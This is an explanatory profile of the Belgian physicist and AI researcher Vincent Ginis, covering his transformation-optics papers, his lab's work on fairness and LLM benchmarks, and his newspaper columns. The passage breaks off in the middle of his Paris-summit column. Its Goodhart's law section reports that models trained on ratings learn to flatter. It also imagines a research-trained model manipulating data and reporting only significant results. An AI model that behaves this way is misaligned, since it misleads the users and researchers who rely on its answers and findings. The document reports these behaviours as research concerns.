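# Vincent Ginis: from the physics of light to research and public commentary on AI

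## Who is Vincent Ginis, and what did he do as a physicist?

Vincent Ginis is a Belgian professor of mathematics, physics and artificial intelligence at the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and a visiting professor at Harvard University. He trained as a photonics engineer and spent more than a decade designing materials and devices that steer light. He now leads a group that tests large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. He told VUB in an interview that the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), the main public funder of basic research in Dutch-speaking Belgium, paid for his doctorate, his postdoctoral work and his first large projects. He also writes about AI in two Flemish newspapers, De Standaard and the business daily De Tijd. His subjects include artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that does any cognitive task behind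 a computer screen at least as well as a human. VUB (2026) still introduced him as an applied physicist when it gave him its Silvain Loccufier Prize, a career award for science with social impact.

### Training

Ginis earned three engineering degrees at VUB, according to the university's profile of him, *Vincent Ginis*: a bachelor's in engineering in 2007, a master's in photonics engineering in 2009 and a doctorate in applied sciences in May 2014. A second VUB profile, also titled *Vincent Ginis*, lists him as an assistant professor of mathematics with four mathematics courses. His main department since 2019 has been Business Technology and Operations, according to researchportal.be's *Vincent Ginis*.

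VUB dates his master's thesis, *Transformation Optics and Metamaterials: The Relativity of Electromagnetic Reality*, to 3 July 2009. Irina Veretennicoff supervised it, with Philippe Tassin as co-supervisor, and both later wrote papers with him. The thesis won a prize from FWO and the technology company Barco that December. VUB's biography doesn't give the title of his doctoral thesis, but his papers from those years are mostly on the same subject as his master's thesis. He received a Solvay Award for his PhD dissertation, but VUB's pages give two different years for it, 2014 and 2016. In 2017 the Young Academy, the Flemish academy of early-career researchers, elected him a member, and he was its co-president from 2019 to 2021.

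### Transformation optics

Most of Ginis's early papers use transformation optics, a method for calculating the material properties that make light travel as if space were distorted in a chosen way. The mathematics comes from general relativity, in which mass curves space-time and light follows the curve. In a laboratory, engineers can instead choose a material's refractive index, which Ginis told VUB "has the same effect on light as the bending of space-time".

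The recipe starts from empty space with an imaginary grid drawn through it. Light crosses this space in straight lines. The designer then deforms the grid, stretching or squeezing it so that the lines run where the light should go, and writes the deformation as a change of coordinates. Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, keep the same form under any such change, provided that the effect of the deformation goes into two material properties. These are the relative permittivity ε, which measures a material's response to an electric field, and the relative permeability μ, which measures its response to a magnetic field. The rule for both is

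ε = μ = J Jᵀ / det J

where J is the Jacobian matrix of the coordinate change, a table of how far each new coordinate moves for a small step along each old one. Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and det J is the factor by which the deformation changes a small volume.

In the simplest case, the designer squeezes space to half its length along z and leaves x and y unchanged. J is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 1/2. J Jᵀ has diagonal entries 1, 1 and 1/4, and dividing them by det J, which is 1/2, gives (2, 2, 1/2) for both ε and μ. A light wave travelling along z has its electric and magnetic fields in the x and y directions, where both values are 2, so its refractive index is √(2 × 2) = 2. It crosses half the thickness at half the speed, so the optical path is the same as before the squeeze. For a wave travelling along x, the relevant values are 2 and 1/2, so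 the index is √(2 × 1/2) = 1, the same as in empty space, because the designer left x unchanged. Because ε and μ are equal, a wave that meets the slab head-on enters without reflection.

Natural materials make this hard to build. Hardly any of them respond to the magnetic part of visible light, so their μ stays close to 1, and a designer who needs a μ of 2, 1/2 or a negative number has almost none to choose from. This is why the second half of the thesis title refers to metamaterials. A metamaterial is built from structures smaller than the wavelength of light, so its optical properties come from its design as well as its chemistry. Ginis's former research group describes the approach in VUB's *Prof. Dr. Vincent GINIS* as replacing atoms with small electric circuits or metal elements.

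The best-known product of the method is the invisibility cloak, a shell that guides light around a hole so that the light continues as if nothing were there. The first one, in 2006, worked at gigahertz frequencies, the range that mobile phones use. A version for visible light followed in 2009, but it was thinner than a hair.

### Three proposals on paper

Ginis's first notable result was a design for an optical cavity that reverses the principle of an invisibility cloak. A standing wave between two ordinary mirrors needs at least half a wavelength of room, so engineers cannot make optical cavities much smaller than the wavelength of the light they store. In *Confining Light in Deep Subwavelength Electromagnetic Cavities* (2009), Ginis, Tassin and colleagues looked for a way around this limit. A cloak is a shell with inner radius R₁ and outer radius R₂, and its designer picks a function f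 that maps each radius in the real shell to a radius in undistorted space. A cloak needs f(R₁) = 0 and f(R₂) = R₂, so that its inner edge corresponds to a single point and light cannot enter the hole. For the cavity, they set f(R₁) = R₁ and f(R₂) = 0, so that the outer edge corresponds to a point and light cannot escape. A ray leaving the central region bends round inside the shell and returns along the line it left by.

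They solved Maxwell's equations for an infinitely long cylinder of this kind and found trapped waves at every frequency, with no leakage. One of the waves they plotted had a wavelength about three hundred times the cavity's outer radius.

The difficulty lay in the materials. Both ε and μ had to be negative throughout the shell, with one component running off to minus infinity at the outer edge. Worse, the design had no tolerance. An imperfect cloak still cloaks, only less well, whereas here the trapped waves disappeared altogether once the physicists shaved a thin rim off the outside. They therefore worked out a second version with rims missing at both edges, which needed only values between −0.15 and −6.76. In the calculation it held a wave more than five times longer than its outer radius, with a quality factor Q of 1.1 × 10¹⁰. (Q measures how slowly a cavity loses energy. After Q/2π oscillations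 about 37 per cent is left.)

Those numbers assume materials that absorb nothing, but metamaterials absorb a great deal. With loss figures from real "fishnet" metamaterials for optical frequencies, the best design reached a Q of about 2,000, or about 320 oscillations, at an outer radius of 0.14 wavelengths. That Q is several million times lower than the lossless figure, though the two designs differ in shape. Ginis and colleagues pointed out that it still exceeded the predicted upper limit for plasmonic cavities, which trap light at metal surfaces. All of this was theory and computer simulation. A follow-up, *Creating electromagnetic cavities using transformation optics* (2012), dealt with the negative values by distorting space around the axis as well as outwards from it. In principle, this allows a cavity smaller than the wavelength limit to trap waves using only "right-handed" materials,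 which have an ordinary positive index.

In the cavity work, the material steers light that already exists. In *Controlling Cherenkov Radiation with Transformation-Optical Metamaterials*, Ginis, Danckaert and colleagues (2014) studied the light that a particle creates inside such a material. A charged particle that moves through glass faster than light does in glass drags a cone of light with it, much as a supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave. In an ordinary material, the light leaves at an angle θ to the particle's path, with cos θ = c/(nv), where c is the speed of light in vacuum, n the refractive index and v the particle's speed. Physicists at accelerators measure this angle to find the particle's speed, then combine the speed with the momentum to find the mass, which identifies the particle.

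At high momentum the method fails, because every particle then moves at almost c and every cone has almost the same angle. Pions and kaons, for example, are common products of collisions, and a kaon is about three and a half times heavier than a pion. In glass with a refractive index of 1.5, their cone angles differ by nearly 6 degrees when each particle has a momentum of 1 GeV/c, but by only about 0.06 degrees at 10 GeV/c.

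Ginis and his co-authors used the geometry of transformation optics to work out the shape of the cone in a material whose properties differ by direction, and then designed a metamaterial that would separate the angles again. VUB's *Publication on Cherenkov radiation selected as cover story of Physical Review Letters* describes it as silver cylinders a few tens of nanometres thick in a non-conducting host. Light behaves in this mixture as if space were stretched in two different directions. Tassin told the university that transformation optics had until then mainly been used to change the paths of light rays, and that the new work extended it to how light is produced. This too was a design, not a detector test. It made the journal's cover, and in May 2015 the Belgian Physical Society gave Ginis its Young Scientist Award (VUB, 2015). The jury judges talks on their teaching quality as well as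 their science, according to VUB's *Vincent Ginis wins Young Scientist Award of the Belgian Physical Society*.

His other proposal from these years involves changing a material's properties over time. A frequency comb is a set of sharp, evenly spaced frequencies with a fixed relation between their phases. Physicists use it as a ruler to measure other frequencies, for example in optical clocks. Combs usually come from specialised lasers. In *Tunable terahertz frequency comb generation using time-dependent graphene sheets* (2015), Ginis, Tassin and colleagues suggested generating one by shining a beam on a sheet of graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon, while a second beam repeatedly raises and lowers the sheet's conductivity.

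In the simplest version of their model, the field that gets through the sheet equals the incoming field times 2/(2 + ησ), where σ is the sheet's conductivity and η is the wave impedance, about 377 ohms for a wave arriving head-on from air. When σ is close to zero, nearly all of the field passes. At 0.1 siemens, the highest value they tried in this version, about 5 per cent does. As the conductivity oscillates, the sheet chops a steady wave into a regular train of pulses. The frequencies in such a train form a comb, with copies of the original frequency ω₀ at ω₀ + nω_mod, where ω_mod is the rate at which the conductivity oscillates and n is any whole number.

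Electrons in real graphene respond with a delay, which the second half of the model takes into account. A slower response makes the pulses less sharp and the comb narrower, but doesn't change the spacing of the lines. With measured values for graphene (a maximum conductivity of 28 millisiemens and a response time of 167 femtoseconds), the calculation gave a comb centred on 3 terahertz with lines 150 gigahertz apart. The scheme is attractive because changing the driving rate would be enough to change the spacing. Ginis and his co-authors presented it as a theoretical proposal with a brief look at feasibility. Other theorists took up the idea, including Altares Menendez and Maes at the University of Mons, who later found that a lattice of graphene ribbons would generate the comb more efficiently than a flat sheet, because resonances in the ribbons make the transmission very sensitive to changes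 in the graphene.

### Harvard and the near field

Ginis moved closer to experimental work at Harvard, where he joined the group of Federico Capasso, an applied physicist known for flat optical components with patterns finer than the wavelength of light. VUB calls his position there a visiting professorship, while Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, called him an "Associate in Applied Physics" in 2020. Researchportal.be lists joint papers with Capasso from 2016 on. The first few, with Lulu Liu as first author, are about measuring the tiny forces on microscopic spheres in liquid or close to a surface.

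The best-known paper of the collaboration appeared in *Science* on 24 July 2020. Its subject is the near field, light that stays bound to a surface and fades within a fraction of a wavelength from it. Such light surrounds any waveguide, a strip or slab that carries light along its length. Most of the energy travels inside, and a thin skin of field sticks out. The field in that skin falls off exponentially with height, at a rate

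κ = √(β² − k₀²)

where β is the propagation constant of the light in the guide (2π divided by the wavelength it has there) and k₀ is the wavenumber in air (2π divided by the wavelength in air). The ratio β/k₀ is the effective index. For infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 µm, the telecommunications standard, and an effective index of 1.5, κ comes to about 4.5 per micrometre, and the field drops to 37 per cent of its surface value over 0.22 µm.

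Microscopists use the near field because it carries detail finer than the wavelength, and it can also push small particles. Lenses and holograms shape free-travelling light from a distance, but they do not work on the near field. In their part of *Roadmap on multimode light shaping* (2021), Ginis and Marco Piccardo explained that the standard technique is to put nano-antennas exactly where the pattern is needed, so that they convert passing light there. In *Remote structuring of near-field landscapes* (2020), Ginis, Piccardo and colleagues found a way to shape the near field from a distance.

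Their device uses a waveguide wide enough to carry light in several distinct patterns, or modes, each with its own β. Two reflectors mark off a stretch of the guide that the researchers call the arena. The reflectors are gratings, and a grating with the right period turns one mode into one other mode travelling the opposite way while leaving the rest almost untouched. Light enters the arena in one mode, hits the far grating and comes back in a second mode. The near grating sends it forward again in a third, and so on until the available modes run out. All these waves are present at once and interfere. Each pair of modes l and m adds a ripple to the brightness along the surface, of the form cos[(β_l − β_m)x − phase], and the gratings set the strength and phase of every ripple. "It's a bit like music," Ginis told VUB, with the twist that "one note generates the other".

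A sum of ripples resembles a Fourier series, the standard way of building any curve out of waves, except that the ripples' frequencies are not evenly spaced. The team's analysis showed that the ripples can still form many shapes. With four modes, the team fitted a bell curve, a straight line and the elephant swallowed by a snake from *Le Petit Prince*, a reference to John von Neumann's remark that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. The fitting is easier because they need only a short piece of a long repeating pattern and can choose which piece.

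The four modes in those examples have effective indices from 1.1 to 3.36. At a wavelength of 1.55 µm, the first would fade over about 0.54 µm and the last over less than 0.08 µm, so the pattern changes shape with height above the surface, and a designer has to choose the height at which it should be correct. Several fields that fade at different rates can also partly cancel close to the surface and recover higher up, so that the light grows brighter with distance before it fades, which a single mode cannot do. Ginis and colleagues calculated profiles with a dark spot just above the surface, a plateau and strong oscillations. They also noted that the further a profile departs from plain decay, the shorter the stretch of surface over which it holds, and that the light in that stretch is only a fraction of the total.

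The experiment was more modest and used microwaves at 19 gigahertz, whose wavelength of about 1.6 cm is ten thousand times longer than that of telecommunications light. The device was a copper strip on an insulating layer, with corrugations in the copper as gratings, and it involved three modes. The elephant in the paper is a calculated curve, although VUB's announcement describes it as near-field light that the researchers shaped to demonstrate the design.

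Piccardo scanned a probe along three versions of the strip while varying the frequency over a 2-gigahertz range. The strip without gratings showed an ordinary standing wave. From this the team derived an effective index of 1.706 ± 0.036, compared with a theoretical value of 1.705. With one grating, the stripes in the map of position against frequency changed their spacing and tilt, as expected when one mode turns into another. With two gratings, a chequered pattern appeared, which the theory reproduced with one adjustable number. This is good evidence that light completes the round trip through successive modes, which is the core of the idea.

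The authors justified the step from microwaves to visible or infrared light by arguing that Maxwell's equations have the same solutions at every scale. That is true as long as the materials behave the same way, but copper is a far better conductor at microwave frequencies than at optical ones. An optical version would also need gratings thousands of times finer. The uses that VUB mentioned in 2020 (sorting molecules for drug development and increasing capacity in data-centre links) depended on an optical version, but the paper contains no measurements of one.

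According to the paper's statement of contributions, Ginis conceived the cascade of modes and developed the theory, with input from others. Harvard filed a provisional patent application. FWO has funded a project on "cascaded-mode optics" since January 2022. To produce a target shape, the 2020 team used numerical fitting to find the required reflection strengths and phases. *Neural Networks for Inverse Design of Cascaded-Mode Near-Field Landscapes* (2026), a later paper from Ginis's group, uses neural networks for the same problem.

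## How did he move into AI research, and what has his group found?

Ginis moved into AI gradually, while still publishing on optics. In the interview for his Silvain Loccufier Prize, he told VUB that many of his best research ideas came from "cross-fertilisation with other disciplines", including through the Young Academy. According to his VUB biography, he took up open science, research evaluation and new ways of teaching at the Academy.

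Ginis has headed the Data Analytics Lab, VUB's research group for data analysis, complex systems and AI, since 4 July 2018, according to researchportal.be. His first affiliation with his present department began on 1 October 2018, though VUB's biography doesn't give the date he became an assistant professor. That same month, an FWO fellowship began to fund a project on intelligible and fair algorithms. The portal lists the project among Ginis's without naming the fellow, who may have been someone he supervised, since it lists a later fellowship the same way and VUB names his colleague Andres Algaba as the holder of that one. In 2020, by his own account, Ginis decided to study large language models, "then still a niche field".

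### From optical parts to biased algorithms

The technical link between the two fields is inverse design, which starts from a desired output and computes the input that would produce it. In optics, the output might be a spectrum and the input the dimensions of a component. Researchers can train a neural network to predict the spectrum from the dimensions, then freeze the network and adjust the dimensions until the predicted spectrum matches the target. Joeri Lenaerts, Hannah Pinson and Ginis worked on this problem in *Artificial neural networks for inverse design of resonant nanophotonic components* (2021). Resonant components are hard to design this way because their response rises and falls repeatedly as the dimensions change, so the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

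A year later, the lab applied inverse design to algorithms that make decisions about people. In *LUCID*, Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues (2022) asked which inputs a trained model treats as ideal for a given decision. Most fairness tests compare outcomes between groups, such as the share of men and of women who get a loan. Researchers have at least 19 definitions of a fair outcome, and some contradict each other except in special cases. Outcomes also don't show how the model reached its decision.

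LUCID starts with 1,000 imaginary people. The researchers drew every feature at random between 0 and 1, so that each sex and each race came up about equally often. They ran each person through the model and computed the loss ℓ, which measures how far the prediction ŷ is from the favourable decision y. Then they changed the person:

X ← X − α ∇ℓ(ŷ, y)

X is the person's list of features, ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing those features raises the loss fastest, and α is the step size, here 0.1. Ordinary training uses the same kind of step to change the model's internal weights, but LUCID keeps those fixed. After 200 steps, the imaginary people had drifted towards the features the model favoured. This process leaves fractions in categories that should be all or nothing, so for each category the researchers set the highest value to 1 and the rest to 0. If the model favours neither sex, the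 final group, called the canonical set, should still be about half men and half women.

They tried this on two well-known datasets. For a model that uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the canonical set became unbalanced by sex, marital status and family relationship, but not by race. For a model trained on COMPAS data, which concern reoffending, the set favoured women and Asian people. They reported that standard outcome tests broadly agreed with LUCID on COMPAS but differed on the census data, especially on race, where the outcome tests showed large gaps.

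The race figures in the 2022 preprint can't be right, however. The model gave a favourable prediction to 24.7 per cent of men and 8.0 per cent of women, so the rate for everyone must lie between those numbers. Yet the preprint gives 47.7 per cent for white people, who make up the large majority of the records. The five race figures also match five of the six figures for family relationship, which suggests a copying error. The disagreement over race is therefore poor evidence that LUCID finds something outcome tests miss, though the method doesn't depend on those figures.

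LUCID needs no training data, but the researcher must be able to compute the model's gradients, so this version does not work on decision trees. Because it draws features independently, it can also start from people who could not exist, such as a "wife" who has never married. A follow-up, *LUCID-GAN* (2023), used generative models to look for unfairness. Algaba described a simpler demonstration to VUB, in which the researchers asked an algorithm to pick 100 ideal candidates for a job. For certain jobs, 99 per cent of its choices were men.

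### Longer reasoning and unreliable grading

The group's later papers are mostly about language models and how to measure them. By early 2025 OpenAI was selling "reasoning" models, which produce intermediate text before they answer. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) reported that the newer o3-mini did better without reasoning at greater length.

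They gave the models Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 problems from mathematical olympiads. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the branch of mathematics, and its successor, o3-mini, did better at its medium setting. On the problems that each solved, the two models used almost the same number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates before its final answer. Setting o3-mini to high raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but at least doubled the tokens, even on problems that the medium setting could already solve.

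Every model gave more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers controlled for difficulty and subject, each extra 1,000 tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium reasoning effort and 0.81 at high. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because models may reason for longer when they can't solve a problem. The researchers acknowledged this possibility, and a broad difficulty rating can't rule it out.

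*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, because it sorts many attempts at the same problem by length. On several competition problems, the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose with length, peaked and then fell. *MMR-Life* (2026), a test of reasoning about several images at once, found that models with longer outputs scored higher, though extra length did not help with inductive reasoning. Ballon and her co-authors were probably right that length alone is a poor guide to ability, but the decline in accuracy per token that they found should not be read as the effect of thinking longer.

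A year later, the group also found a problem with the grading. The 2025 study had relied on Omni-Judge, a low-cost language model that compares a final answer with a reference answer. For *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician reviewed all the problems by hand, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of the tagged problems asked for a proof, which Omni-Judge would not assess, and others referred to a missing picture. Five newer models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each graded the answers.

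| Model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge (%) | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9 | 79.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first when the judge changed. To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians from the group checked 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. They set aside 14 cases with a faulty question or reference answer. They could tell which judge was wrong in 84 of the remaining cases, and it was Omni-Judge in 81 of them, or 96.4 per cent. This error rate applies only to disputed answers, which were about 8 per cent of GPT-5's total.

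Most of the errors were failures to recognise that two expressions were equal. Some cases were elementary, such as an unsimplified fraction, but others were hard. GPT-5 gave one answer in two forms, ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉ and Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ min(n+1−i, 2i−1), and the mathematicians needed a proof to confirm that they are equal.

In 28 cases, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that it lacked a picture or other information needed to answer the question. Of the two judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared nowhere in a particular contest's question papers. GPT-5 answered correctly without seeing the papers, which suggests that the contest was in its training data.

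These results also weaken the 2025 study. The judges disagreed more often on harder problems, which also take more tokens, so grading errors could account for part of the fall in accuracy as token counts rise. The results don't show that every judge is unreliable, though. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that choosing among the three strongest available judges on each of its tasks made little difference to its predictions of model performance, so Omni-Judge may have been unusually weak.

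### Running out of questions

Ginis and his colleagues also helped to write Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions meant to stay difficult after models had mastered earlier tests. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it, and Algaba, Verbeken and Ginis described its construction in the Belgian science magazine *Eos*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and asked academics for questions with a single answer that nobody could look up. A question went forward only if five leading models all failed it. About one in five of some 70,000 attempts passed, and expert reviewers rejected more than half of those. About 6,000 questions remained. The organisers published roughly half and kept the rest to test for memorisation. Both the published and unpublished sets include a few of the VUB group's questions.

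In early 2025 the newest models scored between 3 and 9 per cent, and OpenAI's Deep Research soon reached 26.6 per cent. The three authors warned against reading much into the low scores, because the organisers had selected questions that earlier versions of these models got wrong. They were more worried that models reported about 90 per cent confidence on average, even in plainly wrong answers.

*Nature* published the benchmark on 29 January 2026. The early scores are now far out of date, but the exam was still in use that August. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) noted then that several models score above 90 per cent on the older MMLU test, and that developers of leading models had largely stopped reporting it in favour of Humanity's Last Exam and other harder tests.

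Another problem raised in the *Eos* article was how to check an AI's answer to a question that no expert could answer. The group faced a small version of this problem in February 2026. In *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*, Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to settle a conjecture that the mathematicians Ran and Teng had published in 2024.

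The conjecture concerns row-stochastic matrices, tables of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1. Such a table can describe a system that jumps between states. Its eigenvalues are numbers that describe how the system evolves, and they can be complex. If the system always moves round four states in the same order, the eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i. If it instead has a 50 per cent chance of staying put at each step, the eigenvalue i becomes (1 + i)/2. Ran and Teng had proposed an exact boundary for the non-real eigenvalues of one family of matrices built on a four-state cycle.

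The proof took seven conversations with ChatGPT-5.2 and four drafts, in a cycle of generating an argument, refereeing it and repairing it. The model was most useful for finding the overall route, while human experts remained essential for making the proof correct. VUB's announcement said that ChatGPT "could independently solve a mathematical problem", which overstates what the paper found. Ginis told the university that the work helped dispel the idea that such systems can only reformulate their training data. One successful proof is enough to refute the strong form of that idea, but it doesn't show how often the method works. Algaba expected human checking to become the bottleneck, and thought language models would eventually help with that too.

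### Citations and the dispute over disruptive science

The lab also studies science itself. In *How deep do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices*, published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in July 2026, Algaba, Ginis and colleagues examined how models reproduce researchers' citation habits. Algaba told VUB that models asked for a literature review tend to choose papers with shorter titles and fewer authors. In an earlier paper on the subject, from 2025, the group found that models follow human citation patterns but with a stronger bias towards highly cited papers. If researchers copy the models' suggested references into their own papers, the bias could reinforce itself.

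Citation data are also at the centre of the group's most public dispute. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They had analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which asks whether later work still cites a paper's sources or only the paper itself:

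CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means the paper has displaced earlier work, and a score of −1 means it has reinforced that work.

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. The original analysis contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, most of them with no recorded references, according to The Economist. Vincent Holst, a doctoral student in Ginis's group, and his colleagues checked a random hundred of each and found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references. Such errors were more common in older records, which made the past look more disruptive. In *Dataset Artefacts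 are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), the group added that a plotting mistake had kept these records out of the original paper's charts, where readers might have noticed them.

The group submitted its critique to *Nature* in 2023, and the journal published it on 12 August 2026. Ginis complained to VUB that open-source developers fixed the underlying software error within months, while the scientific correction took almost three years. He said that after the data errors were corrected, "almost the entire decline reported in the original study disappears", but he added that this didn't show science was becoming more disruptive.

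Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the same issue. They reran the analysis with their critics' dataset, exclusions and statistical model, and still found a decline. INSEAD, Park's business school, said the decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also said one in five works in the critics' sample was not research. These included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which often have no references in the first place. Part of the disagreement is about sources. Park's team had mainly used Web of Science, which is not openly available, while Holst's relied partly on a free alternative, SciSciNet. Holst told The Economist that his group had reconstructed the original data and that its critique still held. Funk said Holst's group had done the reconstruction improperly.

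Missing references distort the index, and INSEAD's own statement mentions "the very bias the critics set out to correct". It is still unclear how much of the decline would remain once both sides agree on which records to remove. The title of the *Nature* critique, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", is more cautious than VUB's announcement, which said "largely", and fits the evidence better.

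The index has other problems. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that scores fall partly because papers now cite more work. INSEAD, however, counts more than 100 independent studies that found a decline, including some that use no citation data.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or systems optimise for it. Someone who only needs a thermometer to show a lower temperature can put it in the fridge, which is easier than cooling the room. The CD index would be just as easy to cheat if funders started to reward it, because an author could raise a paper's score by leaving out the references.

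Ginis sees the same problem in AI. A developer can't write down everything that makes an answer good, so the training process rewards something measurable, such as people's ratings. Algaba told VUB that raters prefer replies that open with praise, even when a critical reply is more accurate, and that models learn to flatter as a result. He also imagined a model trained to produce publishable findings, which might manipulate data and report only the most significant results, without bad intentions, because its training rewarded this.

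Universities can create a similar incentive when they judge researchers by counts of papers and citations. Ginis told VUB that as a young academic he was advised to "optimise" how he divided his time, and found this constraining. He called it "somewhat ironic" that part of his research concerned what goes wrong when AI systems are optimised for one metric, since "that insight applies just as much to an academic career". He recruits across disciplines, and every three months his group discusses an unconventional question that has no bearing on its performance figures. He is convinced this approach has strengthened his research, but his evidence is one successful career, and researchers who ignored the same advice and failed to get a permanent post might disagree.

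## What has he warned about in the Belgian press?

Ginis's early newspaper articles, like his lab's fairness research, are about software that judges people. By 2025 he was writing mainly about who controls very capable AI. VUB's copies of several articles are undated, but they can be dated approximately from the events they mention.

### Algorithms that hide a decision

Ginis wrote an early article in De Tijd with Carmen Mazijn, first author of the LUCID paper. It appeared during a European AI Week, while the EU was still working on its AI law, so it probably dates from between 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law, and 2023, when negotiators agreed on it. Mazijn completed a doctorate on bias in AI in September 2023. Ginis and the physicist Jan Danckaert supervised her doctorate, according to the trade magazine Computable.

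Mazijn and Ginis discussed two common reasons for letting software decide who gets a loan, a school place or a job interview. Software is fast, because it makes a first selection and staff look only at the people who are left. It also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas human assessors have prejudices. They accepted both points but thought each had a drawback. Nobody looks again at the people the software rejects, so nobody finds out which rejections were mistakes, and with repeated use the predictions can become self-fulfilling. Mazijn gave Computable an example from policing. If software sends more patrols to a street, the police record more offences there, and the software, trained on those records, then predicts that the street needs patrols.

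The drawback of a uniform rule is that its bias affects everyone. The two argued that the errors in many separate human judgements would tend to cancel out. This is true only of errors that differ from person to person. If 100 recruiters misjudge an applicant by independent amounts, their average error is about a tenth of a typical individual's, but a prejudice that all 100 share doesn't shrink. Experiments with fictitious job applications have repeatedly found that employers disadvantage the same ethnic minorities, so human judgement offers less protection than the article suggests. Even so, an applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same software.

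Their main accusation was that organisations also use algorithms because it is easier to hide a decision behind an opaque system than to explain it. In their hypothetical example, a company that trains a model on its past hires never has to say why it counts one kind of experience and not another, and the model may rely mostly on an applicant's name or sex. They didn't name an organisation that had done this, so the accusation is plausible but unproven.

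They wanted developers to ask whether each such system is needed, what it is for and whom it serves. They also wanted society, not only the designers, to decide which personal characteristics may count, and everyone to have a right to a clear explanation. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a version of that right for decisions based on "high-risk" systems, a category that covers most hiring software. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model works.

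### An article written with GPT-3

In another De Tijd article, Ginis wrote about AI taking over creative work. He described two systems released the previous week, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which turns text into pictures. Both came out in the first week of April 2022, so the article appeared in the middle of that month, more than seven months before ChatGPT.

One of his examples was a puzzle that PaLM could solve. Trevor has driven to see the mountain with all the heads on it, and the task is to name the capital of the state directly to the east. The mountain is Mount Rushmore in South Dakota, the state to the east is Minnesota, and its capital is Saint Paul. The model had to use each fact to find the next, which was still unusual for a language model.

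Ginis pointed out that the new systems were learning to write and design, although people had generally expected automation to take monotonous manual work first. He told readers not to panic, because jobs that depend on empathy were growing and people would still have to supervise the machines. He said it was impossible to know when AI would overtake human intelligence, and that people might not even notice.

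In the last sentence he revealed that he had written the whole article with the help of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Using the model demonstrated his point well, but it makes the article a poor guide to how worried he was in 2022. He chose to publish the article under his name, but some of its calm, balanced tone may have come from the model.

### "Exam time"

The article on Humanity's Last Exam that Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken published in De Standaard has little of that calm. They wrote that the benchmark had appeared in the past week, which dates the article to late January 2025.

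The models still scored very low on the exam, but the three writers were more struck by how hard it had been to find questions the models could not answer. They compared the experience with that of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer program in 2016. They thought academics in one discipline after another were now finding out what Lee had found out about Go.

They printed one of the questions, which gives four statements and asks how many subsets of them are inconsistent: cats eat mice, dogs are strictly carnivorous, mice are really vegetables, and dogs are really cats. On a straightforward reading, the answer is one. If all four are true, dogs are cats, so they eat mice, so they eat vegetables, which a strict carnivore doesn't do. Removing any one statement resolves the contradiction. A patient reader can solve this without specialist knowledge, so it is an odd choice to illustrate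 an exam containing questions that, by the writers' own estimate, only a handful of people in Belgium could answer.

The comparison with Lee goes too far in one respect, because he lost at the whole of his profession, while the academics had trouble with one small part of theirs, writing short questions with a single checkable answer. The exam did not test other parts of research, such as choosing a problem and noticing when an approach has failed. But writing the questions was difficult, as the large share of failed attempts showed.

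The article ended with questions about how people should deal with "technology that surpasses us intellectually" (in Dutch, *technologie die ons intellectueel voorbijstreeft*), and whether they could redefine their role by building something together with the machines. It contained no demands of governments, but Ginis turned his attention to them two weeks later.

### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, political leaders, AI companies and researchers met in Paris for the third AI summit in a series Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023. In De Standaard that week, Ginis compared the meeting to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers discover a comet heading for Earth and politicians put their own interests first. He admitted he had once worried about how often opinion writers would misuse the metaphor.

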